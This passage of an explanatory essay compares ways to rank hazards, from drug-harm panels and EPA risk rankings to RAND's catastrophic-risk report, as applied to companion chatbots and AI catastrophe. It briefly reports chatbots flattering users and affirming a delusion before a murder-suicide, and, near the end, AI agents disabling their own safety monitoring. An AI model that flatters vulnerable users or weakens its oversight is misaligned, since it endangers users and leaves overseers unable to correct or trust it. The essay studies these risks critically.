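Nobody has a count of the deaths that chatbots have caused. The best-known evidence comes from lawsuits. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. In the most prominent case, a mother alleged that Character.AI had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before trial. Three other families also settled their suits against the company.

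A settlement does not decide whether a chatbot caused the harm, so the lack of a verdict is little evidence that chatbots are safe. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families and users, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Larger numbers are available, but they don't measure deaths. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Diel and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has verified the estimate. Many of these people would also be distressed if they didn't use ChatGPT.

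Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These shares are alarming, but they depend on what each teenager understood by "encouraged". Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far justifies monitoring and safeguards, but doesn't show that AI directly causes suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

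Experts can still set a rough upper limit on deaths from chatbots. In the United States, excessive drinking kills more than three times as many people each year as suicide does, so alcohol would have the higher death toll even if chatbots were responsible for every American suicide. Experts can therefore score alcohol above chatbots on mortality, but they can't tell from the evidence whether chatbots should score 2 points or 30.

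Harm to other people is the least studied of the three criteria. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his delusion that she was spying on him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which another man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Such cases can show that a chatbot made a dangerous situation worse, but not how often this happens. Diel and colleagues found only seven papers on chatbots and psychosis. Six were theoretical, and the seventh reported tests of chatbots on simulated users.

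Less dramatic harms could do more damage in total. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. If the effect lasts, it could strain many friendships and marriages. For now, a panel scoring this criterion would have no records comparable to those of crashes and assaults involving alcohol.

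### Claims that AI is worse for children than social media

In September 2026 Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, warned that technology companies were repeating the mistakes of the social media era and that AI might harm children even more than social media had. In the Reuters interview, carried by Claims Journal as *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026), he named suicide, psychosis and weaker critical thinking as risks. Siegel had just become head of a research institute on AI and young people at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Its funders include Anthropic and the foundation that controls OpenAI.

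Google replied that its AI search features help children learn and that parents can turn off access to its search engine. OpenAI said it looks for signs that a user is underage and keeps improving its methods. Neither company addressed the comparison with social media in its reply.

Other advocates agree with Siegel. Luscombe (2026), in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*, reports on a Common Sense Media summit that October, and the title's opening phrase sums up their fear. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, are more cautious, writing that AI and social media pose different risks and that the extent of AI's risks for young people is only beginning to emerge.

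Siegel's warning is a plausible forecast, since chatbots answer each child personally and at any hour, but it does not show that AI already does more harm. To test that, researchers would have to follow similar children over the same period, record the same outcomes, such as self-harm and lost sleep, and separate the effects of AI from those of social media.

The last step would be difficult, because the two hazards overlap. Children see AI-generated videos in their social media feeds, and some social media apps include chatbots. Reuters reported in 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Harm from such a conversation could count under AI, social media or both. A regulator can decide whether to require age checks without settling how to classify the harm, because the same checks could cover both hazards.

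### Adding a catastrophe to the list

The invented list so far contains only hazards that do harm every year. Suppose the panel adds an AI-enabled pandemic that would kill 20 times as many people as alcohol does in a year. It would cause no dependence, and apart from the deaths it would do as much harm to others as alcohol does.

The pandemic scores 100 for mortality. Alcohol's mortality score falls from 100 to 5, gambling's from 20 to 1, and the range for chatbots from 2–30 to 0.1–1.5. The weight on mortality therefore has to become 20 times as large relative to the other two, so the correct weights are about 0.93 for mortality and 0.035 for each of the others.

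| Hazard | Before the pandemic joins | Old weights kept | Correct new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 94 | 56 | 11 |
| Online gambling | 50 | 42 | 6 |
| Companion chatbots | 8–54 | 8–43 | 1–6 |
| AI-enabled pandemic | – | 70 | 97 |

With the old weights, alcohol appears only 1.3 times as harmful as gambling, down from almost 1.9 times. The gap between the pandemic and alcohol also looks far too small. With the correct weights, alcohol is again almost 1.9 times as harmful as gambling, and the pandemic is almost nine times as harmful as alcohol.

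But the corrected list is of little use for comparing the familiar hazards, because they now all fall within the bottom 11 points. A panel that scores in whole numbers could give chatbots only 0, 1 or 2 for mortality. Giving gambling 2 instead of 1 would look like a small change, but it would double the panel's estimate of deaths from gambling.

The pandemic's score of 97 also assumes that it happens, whereas alcohol causes the harm behind its score of 11 every year. If the pandemic had a 1% chance of occurring in any year, its expected deaths would be a fifth of alcohol's (20 × 0.01 = 0.2). On the original scale it would then score 20 for mortality, 0 for dependence and 1 for harm to others, a total of about 8, which matches the lowest estimate for chatbots.

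The same pandemic can rank first or last, depending on whether the panel scores the event itself or its average harm per year. That average would match alcohol's only if the pandemic had about an 11% chance of happening each year. Because there is no past frequency to use, the panel would have to take that probability from forecasters, as the Lancet Commission did.

### Comparing ways to deploy one technology

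A panel can avoid most of these problems by comparing different ways of using one technology. *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, by Dubljević, List and colleagues (2021), used MCDA this way for self-driving vehicles in the United States. Dubljević had earlier criticised the drug panels and proposed improvements to their method.

The group had 19 experts in fields including engineering, computer science, ethics and public policy. For each of four schemes, all of which kept ordinary cars on the road, they scored 13 harms, such as road deaths, environmental damage and lost driving jobs, and eight benefits, such as fewer traffic jams.

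| Scheme | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No self-driving vehicles | Most | Not scored |
| Self-driving vehicles without regulation | Second | Third |
| Regulated, with private owners allowed | Third | Second |
| Regulated, with commercial fleets only | Least | Most |

The four schemes are alternatives for the same country, so the unit of comparison is clear. Only one scheme can exist at a time, so a road death can't count twice. The criteria also suit every item, whereas a criterion such as dependence doesn't apply to a pandemic. Each scheme is a policy that a legislature could adopt, so the result bears directly on a decision. Lists of present drug harms lack that advantage, as Caulkins and colleagues complained.

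The study has its own weaknesses. The experts divided points among the criteria by importance, without comparing swings, so their weights may not reflect how much the schemes differ on each criterion. They rated each harm from 0 to 3, saw the results, and then rated it again on a ten-point scale, so the similar outcome of the second round is not independent confirmation. Most of the experts also co-wrote the article.

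The comparison with the present is the least secure part of the study by Dubljević and colleagues, who treated the status quo as a baseline, scored no benefits for it, and then concluded that it had none. Ordinary cars do have benefits, so only the harm scores allow a comparison with today's roads. The schemes also don't specify how many self-driving vehicles there would be, which leaves the exposure problem unsolved. The preference for regulation over no regulation is more convincing because the experts scored both harms and benefits for those schemes.

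A panel could study companion chatbots the same way, by comparing open access, age checks, a ban for children and supervised use in clinics. It would still have to guess the size of many harms. But if it overestimated how strongly chatbots cause dependence in general, the error would affect all four schemes in the same direction and might not change their order. If the panel were comparing chatbots with gambling, the same error could change which one ranks higher.

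## Comparing risks without a single total

Researchers can also compare hazards without adding their harms together. They assess every hazard on the same kinds of harm, but report the results separately or let users decide how to combine them. This avoids committing everyone to one set of weights, but often leaves some hazards unranked.

### Separate rankings for each type of risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took this approach in *Unfinished Business* (1987), which compared 31 environmental problems, such as pesticide residues on food and indoor radon gas. Over nine months, about 75 of the agency's managers and experts worked in four groups, each ranking the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials. Nobody decided which type mattered most or tried to add the four together, according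 to *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987), by the agency's head of policy analysis.

No problem ranked high on all four types of risk, and none ranked low on all four. Many fell into one of these groups.

| Problems | Cancer and other health risks | Ecological and welfare risks |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, consumer products, workers' exposure to chemicals | High | Low |
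| Global warming, surface water pollution, damage to wetlands | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites and other threats to groundwater | Medium or low | Medium or low |

To put radon and global warming on one list, the agency would have had to decide how much ecological damage is as bad as a case of cancer. Separate lists avoided that decision but still supported a criticism of the agency's priorities. Pesticides and the thinning ozone layer ranked high on three types of risk or at least medium on all four, yet the agency put little effort into them. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, which never ranked above medium. Only an extreme choice of weights for the four types of risk would place hazardous waste sites above the other two problems.

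Morgenstern warns that a risk can rank low because of past efforts to control it. Pollution from factories and towns, for example, might get worse again if the agency stopped controlling it. The rankings also relied on more guesswork than the agency had expected. It had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category, and using separate lists does not supply the missing data.

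In 1989 the agency's new head asked a board of outside scientists to combine the two health rankings, and the ecological and welfare rankings, as far as possible. The board's report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), recommended attaching as much importance to reducing ecological risk as to reducing risks to human health, which amounts to a weighting expressed in words.

In *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, Konisky (2001) counts more than 40 similar projects by the EPA's regional offices, states and cities. Most ranked problems separately by their effects on health, ecosystems and quality of life. Many then merged the three lists, which proved difficult because the harms have no common measure. Even with separate lists, the people doing the ranking have to decide how to divide up the problems. Vermont, for example, treated outdoor air pollution as one problem, while the EPA had split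 it into three.

### Ranking, discussing and ranking again

The 1990 board also wanted the public to take part in such rankings, because it thought science could not replace subjective judgment, according to Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States*. A group at Carnegie Mellon University that included Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff developed a five-step method for this.

1. The organisers define the hazards, usually about ten, and choose the attributes that describe them. Examples are average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event, environmental damage and how well scientists understand the hazard.
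2. Experts write a summary sheet of a few pages for each hazard. Every sheet has the same layout, with a table of the attributes followed by text on how the hazard does harm, who is exposed and what the authorities already do about it.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone. Participants then rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking for each person. Anyone whose two rankings differ thinks about the reasons.
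4. The participants discuss the hazards and agree on a group ranking.
5. Each participant ranks the hazards alone once more, and may depart from the group's ranking.

The method still uses weights to calculate the ranking in the third step. But the weights are the participant's own, and the participant can overrule the result. Fischhoff (2013) lists "Aid, not replace judgment" among the principles behind the design.

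The method's developers first tried it on professionals. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), 218 risk managers ranked health and safety risks at an invented school. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), 23 laypeople ranked ten health, safety and environmental hazards in an invented county in the American Midwest. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports a test with ten environmental hazards in a Chinese city. In 2012, a group of 26 Americans ranked ten threats to homeland security, including hurricanes, pandemic flu, oil spills, cyber-attacks and a terrorist nuclear explosion.

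Agreement rose in every test. The table gives the average correlation between two participants' rankings.

| Participants | Hazards in | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | An invented school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 23 laypeople | An invented county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Five groups of 8–9 people | A Chinese city | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Three groups, 26 laypeople in total | The United States | 0.15–0.44 | 0.54–0.77 |

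Both the risk managers and the 2012 participants also rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at about 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The 2012 test offers some evidence that both better information and deference to the group increased agreement. Participants thought they had learned more from the discussion than they had known beforehand. But their final rankings followed the group's ranking (regression coefficient 0.66) more closely than their own first attempts (0.36).

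Discussion did not resolve the disagreement about the terrorist nuclear explosion. One group ranked it first, another third and another sixth. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought one eventually would. None of these tests included AI, but an AI catastrophe would probably divide people for the same reason.

The method's main drawback is the influence it gives to whoever writes the summary sheets. Participants who know little about a hazard depend on the experts' best estimate, even when the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. The groups are also too small to represent a country, and they produce only a ranking.

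### What holds for any weights

Analysts can also check how much of a ranking holds whatever the weights are. One hazard *dominates* another if it is worse on every criterion, so it ranks higher under any weights. Four invented hazards, scored from 0 to 100, illustrate this.

| Hazard | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 20 |

A dominates C and D, and B dominates C. That settles three of the six pairs. The ranking within each of the other three depends on how much deaths matter compared with money.

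Dominance requires only the order of the hazards on each criterion, so it avoids disputes about whether 50 points means half as much harm as 100, but it becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. If scores on different criteria were unrelated, one hazard would dominate the other in half of all pairs with two criteria, but in only about one pair in 33,000 with the 16 criteria of the British drug panel. Dominance is more common in practice, because a hazard that is bad in one way is often bad in others.

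In the British drug results, alcohol, heroin and crack each scored higher than tobacco for both harm to users and harm to others, so they rank above it however the panel divides the weight between the two groups. None of those three scored higher than another on both. Alcohol, for example, did the most harm to others of the three but the least to users. These comparisons still depend on how the panel weighted the different harms within each group.

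For pairs that dominance can't settle, analysts can try many sets of weights and count how often each hazard takes each place. A common version is called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. In the example, let *w* be the weight on deaths and 1 − *w* the weight on economic loss. A's total is 100*w* + 50(1 − *w*) and B's is 50*w* + 100(1 − *w*), so A overtakes B when *w* passes 0.5. Similarly, D overtakes C at 0.4 and B at 0.8. If every value of *w* from 0 to 1 gets equal attention, the hazards take each place this often:

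| Hazard | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| D | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

A always ranks in the top two and C always ranks in the bottom two. The 50% for A is the share of the weights under which it ranks first, not the probability that it is the worst hazard.

The percentages also depend on which weights the analyst tries. If *w* runs only from 0 to 0.6, B comes first five times out of six. If everyone agrees that deaths deserve between 50% and 80% of the weight, the order is always A, B, D, C, so nobody has to choose an exact figure. People with different values may find it easier to agree on such a range than on a single weight. Analysts can vary uncertain scores as well as the weights, which would suit AI risks, but they then have to decide how wide to make each range.

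### RAND's assessment of six catastrophic risks

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess risks that could devastate civilisation or end humanity. RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published research on AI and five other threats. Its lead author, Henry Willis, had also led the 2004 test of the deliberative method. The report compares the threats in a table but does not combine the entries into a score. Some of the entries appear below in shortened form.

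| Threat | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemics | Human behaviour makes them likelier | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered germs |
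| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of over 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but incomplete records and monitoring |

Based on the table's figures, a supereruption is almost 700 times as likely in any given year as the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid. But the range for nuclear war is too wide to rank it firmly, and the table gives no number for AI.

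Willis and colleagues described AI's possible consequences in words. AI could worsen other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, and lead to "human disempowerment", in which people lose control over their future. The likelihood of these consequences depends partly on human decisions about how to make and use AI systems safely. The team thought the risk appeared to be rising but could not say by how much.

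The report also charts threats by the quality of the evidence and how much of the world they would affect. AI appears twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence". Separating the two is sensible, because evidence about AI-assisted cyber-attacks is little help in judging whether an AI system could take control.

Another study, PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, compared AI with solar flares, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concluded that AI most likely poses the highest risk. It also found AI's potential disasters the hardest to predict, which is a reason to be less confident in ranking AI first. RAND's caution fits the evidence better, but is less useful to an official who has to choose between the threats.

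Planners need to know much less about a disaster's cause to prepare for its consequences than to prevent it. The RAND team was too cautious on this point. It listed ways to respond to and recover from each disaster, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war, but wrote that this was "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. If an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity for weeks, people would need water, food and generators, just as they would after any other long power cut.

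The judgment that there is little empirical evidence about AI is now partly out of date. Companies have since deployed much more capable systems as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and have begun to publish cases of misbehaviour. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. These cases matter because human oversight was one of the RAND team's main suggestions for reducing the risk.

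Some of the new evidence on whether AI makes pandemics more likely is reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But AI models have improved since mid-2025, and the result may not apply to trained biologists. None of the evidence gives a yearly probability of catastrophe, so RAND's description of the likelihood as deeply uncertain still holds.

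### Budgets without a total

Dividing a budget implies weights for different harms, just as classifying drugs does, so officials who refuse to publish a total may only be hiding the weights. Fischhoff and Willis both helped to develop the deliberative method, but they accept much of this argument in *Adolescent Vulnerability*, a chapter on threats to teenagers. They write that finite resources make choices between programmes inevitable, and warn that values can be "buried even more deeply" in unstructured group discussions than in formal analysis.

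The EPA's experience supports the objection. In 1987 the agency was spending more effort on hazardous waste than on radon, but Morgenstern writes that its staff rarely compared one programme with another. The weights were implicit in its laws and budget. *Unfinished Business* avoided a single total, but others later used it to argue that all environmental protection should require cost-benefit analysis, which converts harms into money so that they can be totalled.

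A budget decision usually doesn't require a full set of weights. Suppose an agency can pay for a programme that prevents 20 cancer deaths or, for the same money, one that restores 500 hectares of wetland. Choosing the first implies that preventing a death is worth more than restoring 25 hectares. An official who thinks it is worth 30 hectares and one who thinks it is worth 300 can both vote for the cancer programme. To calculate a total, they would have to agree on one figure, even though both figures lead to the same decision.

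A total of present harm also leaves out what spending could achieve. Morgenstern acknowledges that the 1987 project did not examine how far each risk could be reduced or at what cost. The first recommendation in *Reducing Risk* was therefore to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. Supervolcanoes are an extreme case, because Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption. Officials who compare programmes by their results still have to weigh different kinds of benefit against one another, so they should publish the trade-offs they accept.

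Officials can treat an uncertain probability in the same way. Suppose one programme would certainly save 50 lives, and another, at the same cost, would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would kill a million people. Halving a 1 in 10,000 chance of that disaster would save 50 lives on average, so the second programme saves more if the chance is higher than that. Officials then need to judge only whether the chance is above that threshold. The claim that the programme would halve the risk needs just as much scrutiny, because the threshold would rise to 1 in 200 if the programme cut the risk by only 1%.
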